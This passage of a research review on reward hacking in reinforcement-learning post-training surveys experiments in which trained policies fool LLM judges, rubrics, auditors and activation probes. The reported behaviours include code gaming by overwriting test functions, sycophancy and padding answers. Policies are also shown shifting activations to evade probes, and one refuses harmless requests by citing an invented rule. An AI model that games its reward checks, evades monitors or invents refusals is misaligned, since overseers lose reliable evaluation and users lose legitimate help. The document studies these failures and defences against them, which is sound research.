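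Exploits in these runs were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake. In one example that the 7B judge accepted, every step was correct except the final sum. An audit based on a list of suspicious strings would miss such answers. Accuracy on the policy's own training samples was also misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, but in the four that Wang checked at step 50, most of the rise came from the policy giving its preferred answer more consistently, with no detectable improvement in that answer.

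To measure how deeply a policy exploits a judge, Wang compares the false-accept rate *F* late in training with its starting value *F*₀:

fooled fraction = (*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀)

For the 7B Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the false-accept rate rose from 16% to 47%, which gives a fooled fraction of 0.37. Across the 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69). Judge size reliably predicted the fooled fraction only within a model family. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

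Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance to test whether a larger advantage over the policy protects a judge. If it does, the judge with the larger advantage should take at least as long to be fooled. The 3B judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. The other comparison also went against the prediction. This is decent evidence that the gap between judge and policy doesn't alone determine how quickly the judge is fooled. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge's capability. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Experiments of this kind have therefore left largely untested the situation that Kenton and colleagues studied,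 in which the policy becomes clearly better than its judge.

### Regularization with the correct answer in view

A policy can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge sees the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen2.5 1.5B judge the problem, the correct answer and the policy's full response, and used its grade from 1 to 5 as the reward for correctness. Without regularization, the grades rose sharply while accuracy on GSM8K peaked early and fell. The policy had learned to confuse the judge with unusual formatting.

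The paper's remedy, gradient regularization, penalizes rewards that are very sensitive to small changes in the policy's weights:

maximize E[reward] − γ · ‖gradient of E[reward]‖²

The gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes as the weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that an exploit often loses its high grade if the output changes slightly, whereas a good answer should keep its high grade if its wording changes a little. In the experiments, the gradient grew at about the time exploitation began.

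| Training | Accuracy of the 0.5B policy | Accuracy of the 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge reward, no regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge reward with KL regularization | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge reward with gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based reward, no regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% |

The larger policy started highest and, without regularization, ended far below its starting point. KL regularization made the same reward useful, and gradient regularization worked better still, though neither matched a rule-based check. The paper reports repeat runs only for the smaller policy, so the larger policy's collapse to 1.9% could be unusually severe. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could fail, or even encourage hacking, if a judge gives high grades to a broad region of wrong answers. The fluent mistakes in Wang's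 experiment might form such a region, since many differently worded solutions could contain the same kind of slip.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric splits a judge's task into smaller decisions. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming a likely cause and telling the patient when to see a doctor. The judge gives a yes/no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The policy can therefore increase its reward by meeting one more criterion, even if the answer still fails others.

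In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways that training on a judge's scores can go wrong. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using scores from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, as the reward. To approximate the true standard, a panel of three stronger models from different companies scored the same answers with the same rubrics.

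Judge error was measured every 25 training steps as an exploitation rate. This is the weighted share of criteria rejected by all three panel members, among those the judge had started to credit since the previous check. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The weak judge's reward rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

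A fixed test would have made the weak judge look more reliable. On medical answers from the untrained policy, only 10% of the judge's decisions wrongly credited a criterion. Some of the difference is probably chance, because a verdict that changes from no to yes between two checks is more likely than average to be a mistake. But such random changes don't explain why the rate kept rising.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer didn't state, or accepted content that was merely on the right topic. The difference in outcome also appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain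 by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. The panel of three models preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when it did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

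Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. The evidence is correlational, but the mechanism is plausible because listing what a good answer should contain is far easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Requiring a minimum rubric score would remove the reward for adding material beyond that score, though it would still miss anything the rubric leaves out.

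The researchers also looked for a warning sign that does not require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the policy should rely on the rubric less, and the difference in probability should shrink. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The judge's own score gave no such warning, because it was still at or near its highest at the end of training. Each combination of subject and judge had only one training run, so it is uncertain how well this works elsewhere.

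### Planted biases

In most experiments, researchers have to work out afterwards which of a judge's many biases the policy exploited. Wang and colleagues, a different group from the author of the judge-capability study, avoided this by planting a bias themselves. Their reward was

reward = rubric score + 0.5 · *b*

where *b* is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The rubric score was graded and the bonus was yes/no. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges used Qwen3.5-27B. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format, and the researchers tried each one on instruction-following tasks and on medical conversations.

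The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations, and the rubric score levelled off or fell while the total reward kept rising. In the other two, the feature was rare in that kind of text, and the policy did not exploit the bonus during the run. This fits the exposure result, because training can't reward a feature that the policy never writes.

For each of the six successful exploits, the researchers compared the starting step with how the exploit's feature related to good answers in the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers with a good rubric score, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common.

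| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy generally took longer to exploit features that came with worse answers, probably because GRPO compares total rewards. A low rubric score can cancel the bonus until the policy learns to add the feature without spoiling the rest of the answer. The policy discovered the features sooner when the bonus was larger, but the pattern was the same. Six runs are too few to establish the relationship firmly, but they show that a reward curve can look healthy for hundreds of steps before an exploit appears.

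The late exploits were also the most harmful. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On a separate instruction-following benchmark, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without the bias and fell to 23.7 with the bonus. The rubric scores came from a language model with its own biases, so they were an imperfect measure of quality during training.

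### Exploits that work on other judges

A second judge can check a trained policy only if the policy's exploits don't also convince that judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on GSM8K with a Qwen3-4B model as both policy and judge. The model accepted or rejected its own answers with yes/no verdicts, without seeing the correct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the accepted answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

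Over two rounds, the share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou used exact answer checking to choose the preferred answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen, so the judge's verdicts had caused the inflated pass rate. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason, its accuracy was 76–88%, which left fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept, and the pass rate ended only 9 to 13 points above accuracy.

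Other judges had played no part in the training, but they also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers afterwards.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

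Wang's tests suggest weaker transfer. When a 3B Llama judge graded wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge, the fooled fractions were only 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. For wrong answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges, they were 0.07 to 0.36. The two studies are closer when compared on Llama alone. On the same scale, Zhou's result is 0.17 for Llama, within the range for Wang's 3B and 7B judges, and 0.65 for Gemma. How well an exploit transfers seems to depend heavily on which judge receives it.

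Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own solution before using the policy's answer worked much better than adding judges. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution while grading. With this procedure, a wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. Using it as the training reward kept false acceptances at zero. The procedure requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that can be compared exactly, so it would be of little use for creative writing.

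Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended requests with no answer key. They treated the large model gpt-oss-120b's grades, from 0 to 9, as the true standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate them. They trained three policy models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.

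Some judges gave a grade immediately, while others reasoned first. Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually received the highest possible grade from them, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge only delayed this decline. KL regularization did not prevent it, unlike in the GSM8K result of Ackermann and colleagues. For policies trained with judges that reasoned, the grades from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

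Those policies appeared successful until the researchers read the outputs. One 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them and assess its own refusal favourably. It did this consistently in over 100 outputs they inspected. Changing the judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop gpt-oss-120b from rewarding it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard-prompts section. A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

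How the judges had learned to reason also mattered. The successful ones had first been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this step, gpt-oss-120b's grades of the resulting policies fell again. Possibly, imitation passed on gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its standards, so the policy was trained against a copy of the judge that would later evaluate it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same trick also fooled GPT-4.1.

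These results show that a second judge is much better at exposing exploitation than at ruling it out. If the training judge's score rises and the second judge's score falls, the policy has very probably learned something that only the training judge rewards. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found an exploit that works on both. The exploitation rates of Mahmoud and colleagues are therefore minimum estimates, because they leave out any false credit that even one of the three panel members accepted. A second judge's approval alone is weaker evidence that a method prevents hacking, and the risk of hacking grows with longer training. If Liu and colleagues had stopped after 600 steps, they would have missed the sudden rise that came with the false refusals.

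## Training experiments in which a verdict can cancel other rewards

A policy that earns points for every criterion a judge credits can learn to exploit that judge. A veto uses the judge's verdicts to take points away instead. If *r* is the ordinary reward and *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are verdicts of 0 or 1, the policy trains on

veto reward = *r* × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₘ

One failed verdict makes the whole product zero, however large *r* is.

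Suppose a medical rubric has ten criteria. An honest answer meets six of them, while a padded answer that touches vaguely on every topic gets credit for nine. The developer then adds an eleventh criterion against padding. If the reward is the average over all eleven, the honest answer gets 7/11, or 0.64, and the padded one gets 9/11, or 0.82. The policy still learns to pad, because padding loses one point on the new criterion and gains three on the original ten. If the new criterion is a veto, the padded answer gets zero.

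A penalty can also prevent this trade if it is larger than anything the policy could gain from a violation. *ToolRLA* (2026), which trains agents to call software tools, uses both methods. A wrong tool name multiplies the agent's correctness score by zero, however good the rest of the call is. This worked seven percentage points better than adding the parts of the score. An agent that breaks a financial rule, for example by guaranteeing a return, loses 10 points, while the other parts of its reward can't total more than 3.

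Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a different group from the one behind CARE, derive how the two methods change a GRPO update. Let R be the reward, S the verdict or other multiplier, and μ a group mean. Before division by the standard deviation, an output's advantage is

- adding λS: (R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)
- multiplying by S: R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − cov(R, S)

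Adding the verdict to the other reward R gives it the same weight λ for every output, including worthless ones. If the verdict is instead multiplied by R, its weight is R, so it matters most for the outputs that would otherwise earn the most. This suits a rule against exploits, which are dangerous because they earn high rewards.

A rule that developers call a "veto" doesn't always cancel all other rewards. In *OG-Rank* (2025), a failed veto check sets one rubric's score to its minimum of −3, but the total is a weighted sum over five rubrics. With equal weights, an output that fails the safety veto but is otherwise perfect gets 9 points, while one that passes half the checks in every rubric gets 0.

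When rewards are multiplied, an LLM judge can supply either the veto or the score that the veto cancels. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 supplies the veto. If it decides that a piece of business advice would cause significant harm, the quality score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of ten quality criteria that the advice meets. If Claude wrongly accepts harmful advice, the advice still gets its full score. In *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains models to check text against safety policies, the judge grades the quality of the model's reasoning, and this grade multiplies the reward for a correct decision. The judge's mistakes therefore can't make up for a wrong decision, but the model can still exploit them when its decision is correct.

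### Vetoes against exploits that the policy has already found

CARE, the method of Li and colleagues, adds veto rules during training. At each step, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the judge finds that the policy's answer met a criterion only by a trick, it either rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick, and breaking any such rule cancels the whole reward. If the judge finds no trick, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a stricter criterion. The changes take effect when training returns to the same prompt, about 94 steps later, so a trick is still rewarded the first time.

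The researchers also tried the anti-trick rules as ordinary criteria in a weighted average. They used the same judge and the same procedure for writing rules, though the rules could differ because they depend on what the policy does. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base after three passes through the training prompts. All three benchmarks test how well a model follows open-ended instructions.

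| Training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics only | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Anti-trick rules in a weighted average | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Anti-trick rules as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Anti-trick rules as vetoes, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Complete method, with stricter criteria as well | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

The vetoes beat the weighted average on every benchmark, by one to two points. The repeat runs covered only the complete method, so chance could explain part of this gap. With fixed rubrics, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked at around step 100 and then fell. With the anti-trick rules, the win rate stayed fairly stable whether the rules were vetoes or parts of the weighted average, but it was higher with vetoes. The rules therefore seem to have prevented the decline in both forms and to have been more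 effective as vetoes.

The run without reference answers shows how much a veto depends on good verdicts. Two stronger models each agreed with 95% of the judge's decisions about tricks when it had a reference answer, but with 65% when it did not. Human reviewers agreed with 99% and 67%, respectively. Without references, training with vetoes produced a worse policy than training with fixed rubrics on two of the three benchmarks. A mistaken rule lowers a good answer's score by one point when it is one of eleven averaged criteria, but cancels the answer's whole reward when it is a veto.

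These audits checked whether the tricks the judge flagged were real. Li and colleagues did not measure how often the policy learned to break a rule without the judge noticing, which is how one would expect a policy to exploit a veto. *RLVP* (2026) warns of this problem, arguing that a policy trained against a learned judge of compliance will just game the judge instead, and recommends penalties that a program can check.

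### A veto that gives no credit for compliance

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev with rewards that could be negative, so multiplying by zero would have helped some bad images. Their main reward came from a model of human preferences, which they standardized so that an average image scores zero. They wrote the veto as

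new preference score = *z* − *v* · max(*z*, 0)

where *z* is the standardized score and *v* is 1 if a detector finds an exploit. An image with the exploit falls from +1.2 to 0, or stays at −0.5 if that was its score. An image without it keeps its score and gets no bonus. Ban and colleagues call this a one-sided veto and argue that a bonus for compliance would create another target for the policy to exploit.

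The veto is narrower than the one in CARE, because it cancels only the preference score. An image with an exploit can still earn points for containing the objects requested in the prompt. Compliant images also benefit, since a cancelled score lowers their group's average.

The researchers chose what to veto by examining 205 failures of a policy they had trained without detectors. It had learned to add unrequested garbled text and to drift toward photographs when the prompt asked for another style. A vision-language judge, Qwen3.6-27B, then checked for both faults during training. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model's images to the original model's. The columns are for two preference models, one the researchers trained on about five million human votes and the public PickScore.

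| Use of the detectors | New preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added to the reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| One-sided veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The same detectors did far less harm as a veto than as an added reward, and the veto also did better in GPT-5.4's verdicts, by 9 and 17 points. But the veto was no better overall than using no detectors, so the experiment is stronger evidence against adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward than for using them as vetoes. The veto did seem to change what the model was good at, since clean text accounted for 9% of the model's wins with the veto and 3% without the detectors.

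All of these numbers come from single training runs, and the researchers reported the best of five checkpoints from each. The main results are win rates, which don't measure how many garbled or wrongly photographic images the detectors missed.

### A veto with adjustable severity

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, let a veto cancel part of a reward. Their "auditor" is a small classifier and not a language model judge. It reads the internal activations of the reward model and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine, meaning that it earned its reward without an exploit. The policy trains on

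gated reward = R × A^γ

where γ sets the severity. At γ = 0 the auditor has no effect. At γ = 2, a response that is 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, while one that is 20% likely keeps only 4%.

The auditor first trains against an opponent. A language model called the "hacker" learns to earn high rewards while escaping the auditor's notice, and the auditor learns to recognize what the hacker writes. The researchers then freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy on the gated reward. They tested three exploits. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, length bias means writing longer responses for a higher reward, and code gaming means passing the visible tests without solving the problem. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

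| | Sycophancy | Average length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| After training without the gate | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| After training with the gate | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |
| Best severity, γ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward that genuine responses keep | 81.8% | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| Reward that exploits keep | 6.1% | 5.4% | 7.3% |

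As the researchers raised γ from zero, exploitation fell and response quality improved. At values above those in the table, exploitation kept falling, but the gate removed so much reward from genuine responses that quality suffered. This kind of gate can work with an imperfect classifier, but it must remove much more reward from exploits than from genuine work. Here, exploits lost over 90% of their reward, while genuine responses lost about 20%.

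The auditor may be less accurate than its best results suggest. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassified between 4% and 9% of responses in each class, but they also report an AUC between 0.79 and 0.84. With error rates that low, the AUC would be at least 0.85 for sycophancy and 0.89 for the other two exploits, so the two measurements must come from different sets of responses. The auditor did worse on one of those sets.

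None of the main training runs added the auditor's output to the reward. The closest comparison retrained the reward model itself on the hacker's exploits, which reduced code gaming to 32.3%, compared with 18.4% for the gate. The difference suggests that knowledge of an exploit is more useful in a gate than in the score, although the auditor also differed from the reward model in design and training objective.

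This study comes closest to measuring exploitation of a veto, because the hacker's task is to get past the auditor. The hacker's yield of verified exploits was 0.71 when it trained on an objective designed for evasion and 0.44 when it trained on the gated reward. Beigi and colleagues attribute the lower yield to honest, high-quality responses also earning a high gated reward. The veto thus weakened the incentive to produce exploits but left much of it in place, even for a model trained against the veto.

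Code gaming also rose from 3.8% to 18.4% in the ordinary policy despite the gate. The reported results don't separate exploits the auditor missed from those it detected but that still received enough reward to persist. Auditing was also less effective against an exploit the auditor hadn't been trained on. An auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%.

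### Scores that count only when the answer is correct

Training can also count a judge's score only when the output passes a check that is harder to fool. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example of what happens without this condition. A program lacks a required function, so an automatic verifier gives it zero, but a judge gives it 0.4 for parts of the code. With a weight of 0.5 on the judge's score, the broken program earns 0.2. GRPO makes the program more likely only if the group's average reward is below 0.2, as happens when most of the group is broken. The paper recommends setting the judge's score to zero whenever a program fails the verifier, or using the judge only to break ties among programs that pass.

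Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a longer experiment with this idea, though without a language model judge. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Verma first rewarded only the correctness of the answers, but progress stalled. A later reward added five parts:

reward = F1 + grounding − search cost − repeated searches − invalid actions

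F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and grounding measures overlap with the passages that the search returned. Neither uses an LLM judge, but the policy still learned to raise the total reward without answering more accurately. Between steps 500 and 1,000, exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward climbed to about 0.50 and grounding reached 88%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that long outputs caused the collapse and doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

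Verma's remedy was to let the other four parts count only to the extent that the answer is correct:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (the other four parts)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier is therefore 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for an answer with an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect one. If the four parts sum to 0.5, a wrong but well-behaved answer earns 0.5 under the old formula and nothing under the new one. A perfect answer earns 1.37 under the new formula.

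The gate also removes penalties from wrong answers, so a policy is penalized for wasteful searching only when it answers correctly. Correct answers still earn more than wrong ones unless the penalties are very large. For a perfect answer to earn less, the four parts would have to sum to less than about −1.4.

Verma also ran the later training set-up without the gate, simply adding the same parts together. That run did worse but did not collapse, so the gate can't be the only reason the final system was stable. A run with F1 alone collapsed after the policy started making large numbers of useless searches. The size of the gate's benefit is uncertain because two evaluations of the same final model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the conflict. Verma also did not test whether the policy could exploit the correctness gate itself,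 for example by wording answers to overlap with more possible solutions.

Either factor in a product can cancel the other, so which one acts as the gate depends on the task. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a verifier's reward by the score of a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the model's outputs from human demonstrations, and compares this with adding the two. In a coding task based on the number puzzle Countdown, the policy could easily exploit the verifier in ways that the discriminator easily detected. The sum still rewarded these hacked solutions, while the product reduced their reward to zero, so the discriminator acted as the gate. In bug fixing, the discriminator mainly favoured smaller changes to the code, and the sum and product performed about equally well. Multiplying seems to matter most when an exploit earns a high score from one grader and the other can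 detect it.

### When almost every output fails

The first drawback of a veto is that the policy learns nothing from a group in which every output fails. This happens in 43% of groups of eight if 10% of outputs pass, and in 92% if 1% pass.

Adding rules makes this worse. If an output has an independent 90% chance of satisfying each of ten rules, it satisfies all ten only 35% of the time. Verma likewise warns that a policy that almost never answers correctly can't learn good search habits from a correctness gate. The suggested remedies are to begin with supervised examples, give partial credit or start with easier questions.

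*JURY-RL* (2026) uses a fallback reward when the gate would otherwise leave no training signal. Its policy answers a question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct only if a formal proof supports it. When the proof fails, the fallback lowers the reward of the majority answer and raises the rewards of promising alternatives, keeping the average at zero. Giving every answer zero would waste the computation on that question. The fallback encourages the policy to explore, but it makes the gate somewhat less strict because the alternatives are unproved too.

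In *RLVP*'s tests, agents trained only on a penalty for forbidden actions stopped completing tasks in every run, because an agent that does nothing can't break a rule. A veto avoids this problem because it multiplies the reward for finishing the task, so an agent that does nothing earns zero, the same as an agent that breaks a rule.

### When the veto cancels good outputs

Mistaken rejections accumulate as vetoes are added. If each of ten vetoes wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, and their errors are independent, together they reject about 18%. Screening would only leave those outputs out of training, but a veto usually trains the model to produce them less often. Adding vetoes covers more exploits, but it doesn't make any single rule harder to evade, because an exploit that breaks one rule has to fool only the verdict on that rule.

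A veto can also be wrong because its rule doesn't apply to the prompt. Photorealism, for example, is a fault in a requested cartoon but not in a requested photograph. Ban and colleagues had a language model decide in advance which detectors suited each prompt. When they instead applied every detector to every prompt, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 55.9% with their own preference model. It barely changed with PickScore, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

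### Hard thresholds and smooth multipliers

Abrupt thresholds may cause trouble of their own. In the length-control study, Li and colleagues wanted shorter responses without a loss of quality, so they multiplied the task reward by

1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

where α sets the strength of the length penalty. When they added a length term to the reward instead, the policy quickly shortened its responses and the task reward fell, whatever weight they used. With multiplication the task reward kept rising. In a chat experiment with Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The multiplier produced a score of 92.8 with 1,178 tokens.

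Li and colleagues then tried a hard gate, which applied the length penalty only to responses whose task reward exceeded a threshold. For rewards of only 0 and 1, this is equivalent to multiplying, because a failed answer gets zero in both cases and a correct one receives the full penalty. In the chat experiment, which used graded rewards from a reward model, every threshold they tried left the policy with a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO. The responses also became shorter than the original model's. They blame the sudden jump at the threshold.

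That jump lowers the reward when a response crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the length penalty is 0.2. A response with a task reward of 0.59 keeps all of it, while one with 0.61 drops to 0.41, so the policy does better by staying just below the threshold. A judge's veto has the opposite effect, because an output that passes gains its reward. The experiment also used no judge as a gate, and length is a simple count that a policy can't misrepresent. Its results therefore support multiplying over adding, but they provide little evidence on whether a judge's hard veto trains worse than a smooth one.

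A hard veto is also discontinuous, since it gives no credit for coming close to the threshold. The smooth gate that Beigi and colleagues used gives that credit but leaves exploits with 5–7% of their reward. This is harmless when genuine responses earn similar raw rewards and keep about 80% of them. But if honest attempts at a difficult task earn almost nothing, even that small fraction of an exploit's reward can be the highest score in the group.

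## Experiments that apply the same judge in different ways

Comparing results from experiments with different judges, policies and tasks can't show whether a judge works better as a reward or as a constraint. Wong and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They used the same task, policy and detector to compare a proportional penalty, which works like a judge reward, with a fixed penalty and with screening.

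The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model that answered without reasoning first. Most of the experiments used programming problems from the website LeetCode. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. A loophole allowed the policy to replace the function that runs the tests, so a wrong program could also earn 3.5 points. Nobody told the policy to cheat, but without a detector it learned to in all ten training runs.

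The researchers tried two kinds of detector. The first, a judge (Qwen3 235B), graded each answer from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking. Its instructions described hacking in general but did not mention this loophole. The second, a probe, was a small classifier that read the policy's internal activations. They trained it on examples of deception from unrelated datasets. On a fixed set of answers, the judge flagged 67% of hacks and 3.5% of other answers, while the probe flagged 51% of hacks and 10% of other answers.

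A fixed penalty of 3 points gave little protection with either detector, and most runs still ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct programs. They also counted runs that "degenerated", meaning correct programs became less than half as common as before training.

### Stronger and weaker signals

Wong and colleagues measured the strength of a detector's signal by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. They varied this strength by changing the form of the penalty, its weight and the threshold for flagging an answer. Stronger signals correlated with less hacking (−0.65). When penalties were small or rare, the policy learned to hack without evading the detector, because hacks still increased its total reward.

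For probes, stronger signals also tended to go with more evasion, though the correlation was weak (magnitude 0.24). The researchers measured evasion by running the same answers through the original model and the trained policy and comparing the probe's scores. Because the text is identical, a lower score for the trained policy means that its activations have shifted in a way that hides hacks from the probe.

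Screening entirely prevented this shift in activations. Some runs still ended in hacking, because the policy wrote hacks that the probe couldn't detect even before training. Screening didn't help with judges. A judge reads only the text, so a shift in activations can't help the policy evade it. The judges' signals also varied too little in strength to test whether stronger signals lead to more evasion, so that finding comes only from probes.

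The heaviest proportional penalty, with twice the usual weight, caused a different failure. In 40% of these runs, which used the probe, the policy stopped solving problems altogether. A proportional penalty lowers the reward for almost every answer, and at this weight the average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for a correct program. Among the many wrong answers in a group, those with the lowest probe scores then received the highest rewards, including some trivial programs that made no attempt at the problem. This kind of failure was rare overall, affecting 12 of the study's 670 runs.

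A policy can also learn to evade a probe from false alarms alone. In one run with a very sensitive probe and a fixed penalty, the policy never hacked, but the probe flagged about 60% of its answers at the start and almost none by the end. The share of hacks from other runs that the probe recognized fell from 89% before this training run to 48% afterwards. A developer who looked only at the answers would have missed this decline, because none of them were hacks.

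### How policies evaded the judges

Hacks came with more reassuring text in runs with the judge's penalty. In those runs, 29% of hacks had an explanation after the program, compared with 5% in runs without a detector. No single feature correlated more than weakly with the judge's mistakes, so the evasion probably combined many small changes.

In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% over training. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in those runs, fell by 30–34% on the same answers, so a second judge would have given only limited protection.

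More capable judges worked better during training, but testing them beforehand on the fixed set of answers would not have predicted this. On that set, GLM 5.1 flagged 67% of hacks and 4% of other answers, almost the same rates as Qwen3 235B. Yet policies trained with GLM's penalty solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained with Qwen's solved 12.7%. Asking the judges to reason before grading improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training and reduced GLM's.

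### Average rewards under a penalty and under screening

To separate evasion from ordinary inaccuracy, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, so the policy could not learn which hacks would pass. A simulated detector with 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the real judge, which had 86% accuracy on the fixed set. This is good evidence that a detector's mistakes do more harm when a policy can learn to cause them.

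Random errors also make the average rewards easy to calculate. Suppose the detector is right 90% of the time and the penalty is 3 points. Nine hacks in ten lose the 3 points for passing and keep 0.5 for compiling, while the tenth keeps all 3.5. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, gives this sum:

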